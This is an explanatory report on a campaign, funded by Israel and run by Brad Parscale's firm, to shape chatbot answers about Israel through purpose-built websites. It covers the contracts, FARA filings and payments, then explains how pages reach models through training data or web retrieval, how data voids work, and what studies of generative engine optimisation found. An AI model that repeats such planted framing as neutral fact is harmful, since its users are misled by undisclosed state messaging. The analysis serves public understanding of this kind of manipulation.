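# Israel's campaign, run by Brad Parscale, to influence how AI chatbots portray Israel

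## What is the campaign, and why did Israel start it?

In late summer 2025, Israel's government hired an American company, Clock Tower X, partly to influence what AI chatbots tell people about Israel. Brad Parscale, the political consultant who managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign, heads the company. The chatbot work is part of a wider publicity campaign in the United States that also includes text messages, online advertising and social media posts.

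The American news site Axios reported in *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, published on 25 April 2026, that Parscale's team wanted AI systems to portray Israel more favourably. The team targeted platforms such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It built nine websites and filled them with material that chatbots would be likely to pick up when looking for answers. One, paxpoint.org, is about Israel's commitment to peace and coexistence. Another, factsignal.org, presents the designation of Hamas as a terrorist organisation as a matter of global consensus.

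It was unclear in April whether this had any effect. Parscale's team told Axios that popular chatbots were already using the sites but declined to release data. Axios asked ChatGPT a question about Israel and Hamas, using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. One query to one chatbot is weak evidence either way. Israel's Foreign Ministry did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

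### Who is involved

Parscale was a little-known web designer in San Antonio, Texas, when the Trump family business hired him to build its web presence. He then ran a digital operation for Trump's 2016 campaign that used a large database of social media accounts to aim Facebook advertisements at voters (Burke and Suderman, 2024, *Former Trump campaign manager who used Cambridge Analytica to target Facebook ads*). For that work the campaign worked with Cambridge Analytica, a British data firm that later dissolved while facing investigations over a breach of 87 million Facebook accounts. Trump put Parscale in charge of his 2020 campaign but replaced him before the election, not long after a rally in Tulsa drew a small crowd.

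Parscale's later company, Campaign Nucleus, sells conservative candidates AI tools for writing emails, gauging voters' feelings and amplifying friendly influencers. In January 2024 he told a Christian gathering in California that their movement needed its own AI, texting systems and influencers. "We must not rely on any of their rails," he said of mainstream media and companies. The chatbot work for Israel departs from that advice because it depends entirely on systems that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic control.

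Brad Parscale works for Israel through his company Clock Tower X, which is number 7649 in the US Justice Department's register of foreign agents, according to EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* (2026). His client, Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, hired him through Havas Media, part of a French advertising group. Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel* noted that the forms Parscale filed name Havas Media's German arm. The technical work on the websites was done by Market Brew, a company that models how search engines and AI systems choose their material and in which Parscale's firm is an investor. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that it is a "misconception" to think anyone can persuade an AI system directly. He said the most anyone can do is structure and source information so that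 the system is more likely to retrieve it.

Accounts differ on when the arrangement began. Sludge (2026), an investigative site that follows money in politics, reported, based on federal filings, that the ministry hired the company in August 2025. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* dates the start of Parscale's work with the Israeli government to 18 September, based on the registration papers. The earlier date is probably when the agreement was made, and the later one when work started.

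The plan included chatbots from the start, although the April article could give the impression that Israel hired Parscale for social media and that his team moved on to AI later. The original contract promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", which Axios interpreted in 2025 as creating new text for AI models to learn from.

### Why Israel acted

Israel relies on the United States for diplomatic support from both parties and for billions of dollars in aid each year, and Americans have been turning against it. In Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans*, a survey of 3,507 adults in March 2026, 60% had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier and 42% in 2022. The share with a *very* unfavourable view rose from 10% in 2022 to 28% in 2026.

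Israel had been losing support among Democrats for a long time, and 80% of them now view it unfavourably. The newer problem was among younger Republicans. Republicans as a whole still lean towards Israel, by 58% to 41%, but among those under 50 the unfavourable share reached 57%, up from 50% the year before. *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative* (Alper and Silver, 2026) reports the same divide by age in a larger survey from May 2026, which asked about the Israeli government rather than Israel. In that survey, 75% of Republicans aged 65 and over had a favourable view of the government, against 28% of Republicans under 30.

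The 2026 figures came out after Israel hired Parscale, so they cannot have prompted the contract. The latest annual figures at the time were from 2025, when a narrow majority of all adults and half of younger Republicans had a negative view of Israel. The 2026 figures are also little help in judging whether the campaign works. Pew conducted that survey about a month into the American and Israeli war with Iran, which could have changed opinion much more than any set of websites.

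Israel's friends on the American right were also warning it. Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist who was shot dead in September 2025, had written to the Israeli government that Israel was "losing the information war". In the letter, which Axios quoted, he said that anti-Israel and antisemitic feeling was at "record levels" on social media and was spreading into Trump's MAGA movement.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has given much the same diagnosis. In a May 2026 television interview quoted by the Israeli news site Ynet, he said that the decline in American support "correlates almost 100% with the geometric rise of social media". Pew's longer-term data don't fit this explanation well. Unfavourable views of the Israeli government fell from 51% in 2019 to 43% in 2022, while TikTok was spreading quickly among young people. They then rose to 51% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. According to Alper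 and Silver, American opinion of Israelis soured after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed. Netanyahu could be partly right, since social media may well have shown the war to people who would otherwise have seen little of it. But if Americans are mainly reacting to what Israel does, better publicity can win back only some of the lost support.

Parscale applied the same reasoning to AI. Axios reported that he believed chatbots drew mostly on anti-Israel information and that this fed negative feeling about the country. The article includes no measurements to support this. It is also hard to know what a neutral mix of sources would be, because much of what reporters, courts and aid organisations have published about the war in Gaza is critical of Israel, and any wide range of sources will include a lot of it.

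*Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, gives a harsher explanation. It argues that Israel is spending on AI platforms because it can no longer rely on traditional lobbying. The two explanations are compatible, since lobbying works on politicians, whose support is harder to keep once their voters have changed their views.

### The pitch, and what Parscale says he wants

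In late 2024, Parscale flew to Israel to present his idea to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Ynet summarised in July 2026. He told officials that his own companies, and others he had invested in, were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" in the fight against misinformation and hatred of Jews. Months earlier, Burke and Suderman had quoted him as saying that he was "helping over there a lot with the war with Hamas".

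The contract's stated purpose is a nationwide campaign "to combat antisemitism". A Foreign Ministry official told Time magazine that the campaign was also meant to stop young conservatives from drifting away from Israel. The official said Parscale had argued that he was uniquely placed to reach them because of his role in Trump's campaign and his knowledge of MAGA culture. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) reports the official's remarks and Parscale's reply. Parscale acknowledged that keeping young conservatives on Israel's side was one goal, but strongly denied any attempt to undermine Trump's policies.

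He also told the Wall Street Journal that one goal was "to understand the biggest concerns people have about Israel and fight them", and to tell the Israeli government what people said. In the Washington Examiner's March 2026 article *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war*, he rejected the label "foreign influence campaign" and said his team was answering demonstrably false claims by Iran.

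Fighting antisemitism, correcting false claims and holding on to Republican voters are different aims, though they can overlap. Kirk's letter, for example, didn't separate hostility to Jews from hostility to Israel. Hiring Parscale makes most sense if holding on to Republican voters was important from the start, since a former Trump campaign manager is an obvious choice for reaching Trump's voters but an unusual one for fighting antisemitism in general.

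Israelis call their country's efforts to make its case abroad *hasbara*, Hebrew for "explanation". Some of these efforts have been covert. Michigan Public (2024), an American radio network, described an earlier Israeli campaign that ran several seemingly unconnected websites. One of them graded American universities as "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students. The sites shared an internet address, which suggested a common owner. Technology companies that looked into the campaign found little sign that it had caught on. Clock Tower X, by contrast, has publicly named its client, as American law requires.

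### What American law requires

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 with Nazi propaganda in mind. It applies to people and companies in the United States who act at the request, or under the direction or control, of a "foreign principal", which can be a government, party, company or individual abroad. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to do certain kinds of work for that principal, such as trying to sway American officials or the public on policy, handling publicity, or raising and paying out money. Exemptions include diplomats, ordinary commerce and some legal work, but a publicity firm that promotes a foreign government to Americans is clearly covered. How far the duty to register extends to influencers paid through intermediaries is disputed.

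FARA requires registration so that Americans can find out who is paying for foreign propaganda. It does not ban the propaganda or require government permission for it. A registrant names the foreign principal, files the contract, and reports every six months on what it received, spent and did. Employees and subcontractors who take a direct part file their own short forms. The Justice Department puts the documents online, where reporters find them. Wilful failure to register is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

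These filings can be very specific, but they have limits. On 28 October 2026 another American firm, Starboard, registered to run a 120-day, $500,000 "persuasion pilot" for Israel. *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the contract requires Starboard to deliver a figure for "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice", apparently the price of changing one person's mind about Israel. A work order in Clock Tower X's papers schedules advertising month by month through October 2026, but as EconoTimes pointed out, a schedule does not establish how much the company spent.

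FARA also requires an agent who distributes material for a foreign principal to label it with a conspicuous statement of who is distributing it and for whom, and to send the Justice Department a copy within 48 hours. The label on the campaign's websites names Clock Tower X and the State of Israel. Parscale rejects the charge of secrecy on the grounds that his filings had already disclosed the activities. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner. That is a fair answer for someone who visits one of the websites and reads as far as the label, but someone who asks a chatbot may never see the page. FARA does not require an AI company to repeat the label when its chatbot paraphrases the page.

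### Dates

- Late 2024: Parscale presents his proposal to officials in Israel.
- August 2025: Israel's Foreign Ministry hires Clock Tower X through Havas Media, by Sludge's reading of the filings.
- 18 September 2025: Parscale starts work for Israel, according to his registration.
- December 2025: An update to the contract enlarges its budget.
- 7 January 2026: An Alabama woman receives a text from "Friends for Peace", as told in Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts*.
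- March 2026: The Washington Examiner reports on at least 11 campaign websites.
- 25 April 2026: Axios describes the effort to influence chatbots.
- 28 May 2026: The Intercept (2026) traces Israeli money from Parscale to other firms.
- 13 or 14 July 2026: Time publishes its investigation (accounts of the day differ).
- 16 July 2026: Parscale denies Vice President JD Vance's charge of sabotaging talks with Iran, in the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*.
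- 29 July 2026: The campaign enters a database of AI incidents, as the OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026).
- 27 August 2026: Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*, describes a separate Israel-backed operation, the Hanover Institute.
- 28 October 2026: Starboard registers as an agent for Israel.
- 2 November 2026: EconoTimes reports that two people whom Drop Site News linked to a Republican Senate campaign in Michigan had filed forms under Clock Tower X's registration.

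## What does the contract require, and who has been paid?

Responsible Statecraft reported that Clock Tower X drafted its first contract for Israel on 27 August 2025, and that another American public relations firm, SKDK, ended its registration as an agent for the same client two days later. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), an unsigned article that an AI model helped to research and draft, dates the signing to 8 September, ten days before Parscale registered.

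The Foreign Ministry deals with Havas Media through LaPam, the government's advertising agency. Yet Clock Tower X's point of contact is Eran Shayovich, the ministry's chief of staff. On LinkedIn, Shayovich says he leads a campaign called "project 545" to strengthen Israel's public diplomacy. Parscale's contract is with Havas, an advertising company in Frankfurt, but Havas seems to handle the payments rather than act as the client.

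### What Clock Tower X agreed to deliver

Most of the contract is an order for advertising. According to *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025), Clock Tower X must produce at least 100 "root creative assets" (original videos, graphics, audio clips and pieces of writing) a month. It must also produce 5,000 variants a month, or about 50 versions of each original. Advertisers often run many slightly different versions of an ad to find out which ones people respond to. At least 80% of the content must suit Gen Z, people born between about 1997 and 2012, on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

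The firm must also deliver 50 million paid impressions a month at an average price below $2 per thousand. An impression is one display of an advertisement, so a single person can account for dozens of them. At that price, 50 million impressions cost less than $100,000, which is under a fifteenth of the $1.5 million that Havas was paying each month. Paid impressions are also weak evidence of interest. The most popular video on the campaign's YouTube channel, Allies for Peace, had about 8,900 views when the independent journalist Jack Poulson looked at the channel for *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*.

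Clock Tower X also agreed in the contract to work pro-Israel messages into the programmes and websites of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster. Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer, so he is both the contractor who promises the coverage and an executive of the company that provides it.

The remaining clauses deal with what people find when they look something up. Clock Tower X must run monthly search engine optimisation campaigns, which means writing and arranging web pages so that Google or Bing will rank them higher. It must use Market Brew's software to "improve the visibility and ranking of relevant narratives". It also promises to deploy websites and content for "GPT framing results". GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The phrase most likely means getting chatbots to describe Israel and its conflicts in the terms the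 campaign prefers.

The chatbot clause is far vaguer than the advertising clauses. Reports of the contract give monthly figures for content, variants and impressions, but none for chatbots. The clause requires Clock Tower X to deploy websites and content, which it could arguably do by putting the sites online, even if no chatbot ever used them. A measurable version might have required that a chatbot cite the campaign's pages in a certain share of its answers to a hundred listed questions about Israel.

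The Washington Examiner reported that Israel would judge the firm's performance by the "sentiment movement" its content achieved among the people it reached. The contract also required a "cultural, demographic, and sentiment research report" within 30 days, which could serve as a baseline. But people who see the campaign will also see news about Israel, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two. That would require comparing them with a similar group who had not seen the campaign. None of the accounts of the contract mentions such a group, or a fee that depends on the result.

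By July 2026 officials in Jerusalem were frustrated with what they had got for the money, according to Ynet's summary of the Time investigation.

### The stated purpose

The contract's stated purpose is to combat antisemitism, but the Foreign Ministry official who spoke to Time described a different sales pitch. Common Dreams, a left-leaning American news site, quoted the official as saying that Parscale had offered "to improve Israel’s reputation among young conservatives".

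The contract's clauses fit the official's account better than the stated purpose. The focus on Gen Z and the use of Salem, a conservative broadcaster, match the official's reference to "young" "conservatives". Search rankings and chatbot answers about Israel also affect the country's reputation more directly than they affect prejudice against Jews. Someone worried about antisemitism among young people on the right, as Charlie Kirk was, might choose the same audience and broadcaster, which gives the stated purpose some support. But a campaign mainly about antisemitism would presumably measure attitudes to Jews, and the published descriptions of the contract don't suggest that this one does.

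The wording on the forms has hardly changed since. In June 2026, after the campaign had added a website devoted to criticizing Iran, Parscale again gave the purpose as combating antisemitism.

### From $6 million to $46.5 million

Under the first contract, Havas was to pay $6 million, at $1.5 million a month for four months, through the end of December 2025. Shaw reported that Parscale's firm also agreed to put in matching funds. If it matched Havas dollar for dollar, the campaign had $12 million for those four months, half of it from Israel. Contractors don't usually help pay for a client's campaign, and the totals reporters have published since leave this money out.

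Clock Tower X filed an update on 26 December, but accounts of it leave the total value of Israel's commitment unclear. Poulson described an increase in the contract's value from $6 million to $9 million, and Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) used nearly the same words. The Washington Examiner described the newer contract as a lump sum of $6 million plus an "advertising budget" of $3 million. Israel had committed $9 million altogether if the $6 million in the update was the original $6 million, or $15 million if it was new money.

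Clock Tower X's later receipts support the larger total of $15 million, the sum of $6 million and $9 million. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* reported that the firm had received over $15 million from Havas, based on the firm's six-monthly statement, which the U.S. Department of Justice recorded on 18 May 2026. The match could be a coincidence, because Havas may also have paid something early for the spring. But the smaller total of $9 million plus the $4.5 million that Havas later scheduled for April comes to only $13.5 million, and adding May's $4.5 million would bring it to $18 million.

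The largest increase came in a work order dated 2 June 2026, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed five days later. It lists $4.5 million for each of the seven months from April to October, three times the original monthly rate. April and May were already over by the date of the order, so it seems partly to have formalized an arrangement that was under way.

| Agreement | Terms | Amount |
|---|---|---|
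| First contract, 2025 | 4 months at $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Update of December 2025 | $6 million plus $3 million for advertising | $9 million |
| Work order of 2 June 2026 | 7 months at $4.5 million | $31.5 million |
| Total, if the December sum was all new money | | $46.5 million |

The widely reported total of $46.5 million is right if the December update added $9 million to the first contract. If the update instead raised that contract's total to $9 million, the sum is $40.5 million. Based on the receipts, $46.5 million is the better estimate. Many reports describe it as the value of a single contract, but it covers three successive agreements.

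### Why the reports disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from reporters counting different things at different times. TRT World's *Israel hired former US campaign aide to lead AI influence project*, citing an Axios article from April 2026, reported that Israel had paid $9 million so far and had recently renewed the contract. That is hard to reconcile with the statement Clock Tower X filed a few weeks later, which listed receipts of over $15 million. Most likely, $9 million was the value of the December agreement, not the total paid to date.

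In July 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist also repeated the outdated rate of $1.5 million a month from Time's investigation, although the work order on file already provided for three times as much. The $45 million in some reports is probably $46.5 million rounded down, since no combination of the amounts in the filings adds up to $45 million.

The figures of $15 million and $46.5 million are compatible. Clock Tower X had received $15 million by the time of its May statement, while Havas had agreed to pay $46.5 million, including for months still to come. When the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) used the larger figure on 28 July, $13.5 million of it was for August, September and October.

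That article's description of the $46.5 million is a more serious problem. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft and argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, called it a contract to try to influence chatbots. Influencing chatbots was one of many clauses in the first contract, and the June 2026 work order has no line for it, since all seven lines are labeled "Digital Advertising".

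The "Digital Advertising" label may cover other work as well. At the first contract's ceiling of $2 per thousand impressions, $4.5 million would buy 2.25 billion impressions a month, 45 times the original minimum. If the money was all for advertising, the campaign was either planning a huge expansion or paying much higher prices. The rest of the filing doesn't settle which explanation is right. In the space for a full description of how the registrant will carry out the agreement, Parscale wrote "Monthly fee for services". In the section on the firm's activities, he wrote "Activities consistent with the registration". Some of the money may well pay for websites aimed at chatbots, but these papers don't show how much.

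### The companies that Clock Tower X paid

The Intercept reported that Clock Tower X had received about $15 million from Havas and directed $13 million of it to other companies, several of which belong to Parscale or his political allies. The table lists the payments that The Intercept found in the May 2026 statement.

| Company | What it does | Connection to Parscale | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
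| SparkFire Technologies | Sends AI-written text messages | None described | $6 million |
| Portman Road Strategies | Media placement, consulting, polling and advertising | Run by Mike Shields, a longtime ally | Just under $5 million |
| Salem Media Representatives | Sells advertising for Salem Media | Parscale is an executive of the parent company | Over $500,000 |
| Three Tech | Develops software | Linked to a group of firms that Parscale runs | Close to $500,000 |
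| Eyesover | AI company | One of Parscale's own companies | No figure reported |

The four known payments total about $12 million. That leaves roughly $1 million for Eyesover and any other recipients, and about $2 million that Clock Tower X either kept or had not yet spent.

Shields is more important to the project than the payment suggests. He has been chief of staff of the Republican National Committee, and during Trump's first term he and Parscale regularly recommended each other to Republican campaigns. The Intercept counted 18 team members at Clock Tower X, 14 of whom worked for Convergence Media, another firm that Shields leads. A Republican political consultancy is doing much of the work of Israel's campaign, using its existing staff and methods.

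Parscale also has links to companies on the list. Eyesover shares an address in Medina, Ohio, with Clock Tower X, and a marketing firm at the same address lists Three Tech as a "certified partner". The payments to Salem, which The Intercept first reported, went to a subsidiary of a company where Parscale is an executive. Someone deciding how to divide Israel's money therefore had a financial interest in where some of it went. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, and political consultants often hire companies they know. Neither Parscale nor the firms responded to The Intercept's questions.

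A company called Jackson Parker may also be involved. Parscale founded its Florida branch in early 2025 with Tim Dunn, a Texas oil billionaire and major Trump donor. One of its job advertisements described a mission of fighting antisemitism and explaining Israel's value as an ally, and required the person hired to comply with FARA. A Three Tech employee shared Jackson Parker's advertisements with the words "come work with us". The Intercept reported no payment to Jackson Parker, so the evidence of its involvement is the advertisements and a shared office in Ohio.

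### How much went on chatbots?

No filing found so far lists the cost of influencing chatbots separately. SparkFire uses its own bots to exchange texts with people, which is different from changing what ChatGPT or Claude tells its users, although the texts often link to the campaign's websites. SparkFire's $6 million is easy to mistake for spending on influencing chatbots because The Intercept calls the firm an "AI chatbot company".

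The Intercept doesn't mention Market Brew, which did the technical work on those websites, in its account of the payments. Three Tech and Eyesover, both technology companies, could have contributed to that work, but their known or possible share of the payments is small.

The May figures allow a rough estimate of how much went to the chatbot work. Subtracting SparkFire's texts, Portman Road's fees and Salem's advertising from the $15 million leaves about $3.5 million for the websites, the software, Clock Tower X's own staff and its profit. By that estimate, the chatbot work took well under a quarter of the money. The estimate may be too low, because the Washington Examiner reported that staff from Convergence Media helped to set up the websites, and some of Portman Road's fee may have covered their work. Even so, it seems very unlikely that the chatbot work took most of the $15 million, since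 SparkFire alone received $6 million.

The chatbot work could be important even if it takes only a small share of the budget. Advertisers pay each time someone sees an ad, whereas a web page costs money mainly to write, and any number of chatbots can then read it. If the method works at all, it could be one of the cheapest parts of the campaign.

### Has the work continued?

Clock Tower X was still active in the summer of 2026. Between 18 May and 2 August, the Justice Department recorded 38 filings of campaign material from the firm and eight forms for individual workers. Three of those workers registered on 31 July, so the team was still growing.

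There is little evidence about payments after that. The June work order runs until 31 October, and an EconoTimes article about workers on the project, published two days later, mentioned no newer one. An anonymous user of the social network UpScrolled, GenXGirl1994 (2026), claimed in mid-October that Israel had paid Clock Tower X "another $9 Million" on 24 September and that the firm had then placed advertisements in Des Moines, Iowa. No known filing confirms either claim. If the payment was made, it may have been due under the June work order, since $9 million is exactly two months at that order's rate.

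It is unknown whether Havas renewed the contract for November. The firm's next six-monthly statement should show more clearly how much of the $31.5 million was paid. If the firm files at the same interval as before, it was due around mid-November 2026.

### Israel's public diplomacy budget

Israel's whole budget for hasbara is many times larger. The Intercept put it at $150 million in 2025 and $730 million in 2026. The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*, a longer paper on Israeli influence in the United States, gives over $190 million for 2025 and a proposed 2.35 billion shekels, or $750 million, for 2026. Exchange rates could explain the small gap between the 2026 figures. The 2025 figures may cover different spending, because at least eight other ministries help the Foreign Ministry coordinate the work. On either set of figures, the budget roughly quadrupled or more in one year.

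Parscale's $6 million was about 4% of the 2025 budget reported by The Intercept. If the $9 million from December counts towards 2026, his agreements for that year come to $40.5 million, or between 5% and 6% of the $730 million budget. Israel spends the rest on things like social media campaigns, work with civil society groups and trips to Israel. In 2025 the Foreign Ministry sponsored 300 delegations with 6,000 participants from 70 countries. Havas also pays other American firms under separate agreements that are not part of Parscale's total. These include a $100,000 work order for a company called Piro, reported by The Jerusalem Post.

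Clock Tower X is, however, very large compared with Israel's other registered agents in the United States. Its first contract was worth ten times SKDK's $600,000. The Quincy Institute calculated that Israeli clients had spent more than $100 million on all their FARA-registered agents since 2023, and expected Israel to spend more than any other country in 2026. If Havas paid the June work order in full, Clock Tower X, an Ohio firm, received $31.5 million for seven months' work.

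## How can new web pages change a chatbot's answer?

In its contract, Clock Tower X promises websites that will influence chatbots but doesn't explain how. This could happen in two ways. An AI company might include the pages in the training data for its next model, which is how Axios first interpreted the contract. Or a chatbot might find the pages in a web search while answering a question, as Market Brew's founder described. Training takes months and its effects are hard to trace. Pages found through search can change an answer within days, but only if the chatbot searches the web and the pages rank high enough in the results.

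### How a page becomes training data

Developers usually start with a crawl, a huge collection of web pages that a program gathers by following links. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive of such collections. Leading AI companies publish little about what they do next, so the clearest accounts are of open models. The report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the process for one such model. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl collections and kept 9.7 billion, or about one in 26, after removing unsuitable pages and duplicates. The main stage of training used 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

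A new page has to get through filtering before a model is trained on it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Its developers stripped out menus and other clutter, blocked known malicious sites and kept only English and Chinese text. They then removed near-copies and used other AI models to judge the quality of what remained. A campaign may therefore gain little from putting much the same text on several websites. Some developers also filter for political reasons. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes special filtering of Russian-language data to reduce state propaganda in it.

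During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. What the model learns about Israel is the combined effect of an enormous number of passages, not an orderly library of pages it can consult later. Developers usually can't tell which passages led to a particular sentence in an answer. Further training, meant to make the model helpful and safe, can change its answers again.

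A new web page can take a long time to affect a chatbot through training. Olmo 3 used web pages collected up to December 2024, about a year before its report came out. JoyAI-LLM Flash used pages up to October 2025, and its report followed in April 2026. A model with an October 2025 cut-off could have learned almost nothing from a campaign that started in September 2025. The effects of training also last, because deleting a web page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

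### How a chatbot finds a page

A new web page can change an answer through retrieval only if the chatbot searches the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may do so automatically when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question as one or more queries, sends them to a search provider and sometimes follows up with more specific queries after seeing the results. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about new cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for "CHS-114 conference 2025", even though the researcher never mentioned CHS-114. A page therefore has to match the chatbot's searches, which may differ considerably from the user's question.

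The search system ranks the pages it finds, often in two stages. A fast method picks out candidates, and a slower one reorders them by how well their passages fit the query. The chatbot then reads passages from the pages near the top and writes its answer. OpenAI says only that such answers "may include citations", and a page can influence an answer that doesn't link to it. OpenAI also says it ranks results by several factors and doesn't guarantee any website a place.

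Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, expresses the chance that a chatbot cites a page as a product of three probabilities:

P(cited) = P(chatbot searches) × P(page found, if it searches) × P(page cited, if found)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot searches the web to answer half of all questions on a topic, finds a certain page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 40% of the times it finds it. The page is then cited in 2% of answers. Even if better writing made the chatbot cite the page every time it found it, the figure would rise only to 5%.

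The first probability, that the chatbot searches the web, can be low. In one study that Martinez reviewed, ChatGPT didn't search in 57.8% of runs. That study used a small set of Swiss queries, so the rate for questions about Israel could be very different. When a chatbot answers without searching, a page can affect the answer only if the model learned from it in training.

Results also change over time. When researchers repeated queries two months apart, only 18% of the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited were the same, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot uses a website has to ask each question several times, in different words and on different days.

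### An example with ten new pages

Suppose a campaign publishes ten new pages. The numbers in this table are invented, though the size of the training set is close to Olmo 3's.

| What the ten pages compete with | Existing pages | New pages as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A whole training set | 10 billion | One in a billion |
| A widely covered question, such as why the war in Gaza began | 400 strong sources | 2.4% |
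| A narrow question, such as which route one aid convoy took | 3 sources | 77% |

If the chatbot read ten pages picked at random before answering the question about the war, it would read at least one of the new pages about 22% of the time. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because search engines usually rank established newspapers and reference works above unfamiliar websites. Even if the chatbot did read a new page, it would have nine others to draw on.

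Only 13 pages exist for the question about the convoy, and three of them are older sources. The chatbot reads ten pages, so at least seven must be new, even if the search engine ranks the older sources first. The campaign could therefore supply most of what the chatbot reads without outranking the older sources.

The example may overstate how easily the campaign could succeed. A search engine may show only one or two pages from the same website, and a chatbot may warn the user that it found little independent evidence. But ten pages that would be negligible in a training set can dominate the search results for certain questions.

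### Data voids and the wording of a question

The convoy question is a data void. The term originally described a weakness of search engines, which return whatever exists when good sources are scarce. Chatbots that rely on search engines have the same weakness. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots.

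Some voids arise because no reliable outlet has covered a subject, but people can also create them. If one side in a dispute invents a term, at first most pages containing it will come from that side. An article by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes how fringe sites can repeat specific terms until AI systems pick up the false story attached to them.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested how often chatbots support false Russian claims and link to the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions based on such claims, repeating each one to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% linked to the Pravda network. Of the 34 answers with such links, 14 were to highly specific questions from an earlier test by the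 company NewsGuard, and 20 were to questions that the researchers had matched to details in Pravda stories. None were to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that gaps in reliable information explained the links better than deliberate manipulation. The two explanations overlap more than the paper's title suggests, since someone can fill a gap on purpose. But the study shows that a campaign's opportunities depend heavily on what people ask. It was small and tested models that companies have since replaced.

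A study of 112 start-ups that Martinez reviewed found the same kind of difference. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the companies' products when a question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions about that type of product. A test that includes a website's name or unusual phrases will therefore exaggerate how often ordinary users come across its material. Even so, when Axios asked ChatGPT a question in one campaign website's own wording, ChatGPT did not cite that site.

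When one side of a political dispute dominates the results a chatbot retrieves, the chatbot's answer can change. Li, Haider and colleagues tested this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) with 720 queries about 251 disputed territories. They asked four models which country each territory belonged to and controlled what the models could retrieve. When a model retrieved articles only from one claimant's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments mainly aim at foreigners.

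Mixing state media from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but no more accurate when Li and colleagues compared them with Wikipedia. They used older models, including GPT-4o, and chose the sources themselves. A chatbot searching the open web about a well-known dispute would normally find a much wider range of sources.

### Does rewriting a page help?

Generative engine optimisation began as advice for businesses worried about losing visitors to chatbots. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the field in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 queries and the top five Google results for each. They then gave the results to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and tested nine ways of rewriting one of the five pages.

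Adding quotations worked best, raising the page's average share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2% on a measure that gives more weight to text near the beginning. Companies selling these services often present this relative increase of about 41% as a promise of "up to 40%" more visibility. But the page was already among the five that the model received, so the experiment did not test whether a chatbot would have found it. The five shares also had to add up to 100%, so a page could gain only if others lost. When the researchers added citations to sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115%, while the top-ranked page lost 30%.

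Later researchers automated the rewriting. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes a system that learns which features make a chatbot more likely to use a page, then rewrites pages to include them. The system improved measures of the pages' visibility in the chatbot's answers by 36% on average. As in the 2023 study, the chatbot already had the pages and did not have to find them.

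*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects. It used over 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents to test whether rewriting a page made the chatbot cite it earlier. Only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject brought a statistically significant improvement, all of them in product recommendations. There was no significant improvement in question answering, which comes closest to Israel's campaign because it included debates on controversial subjects.

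On the debate questions, adding statistics moved a page down by 0.8 places on average. Moving the page to the top of the list the chatbot received brought its citation forward by about 1.5 places. These results differ from the 2023 results partly because of how they were measured, since a chatbot can write more about a page without citing it sooner. Puerto and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as more of the competing pages used the same methods, and Israel's critics could copy the campaign's techniques if they worked.

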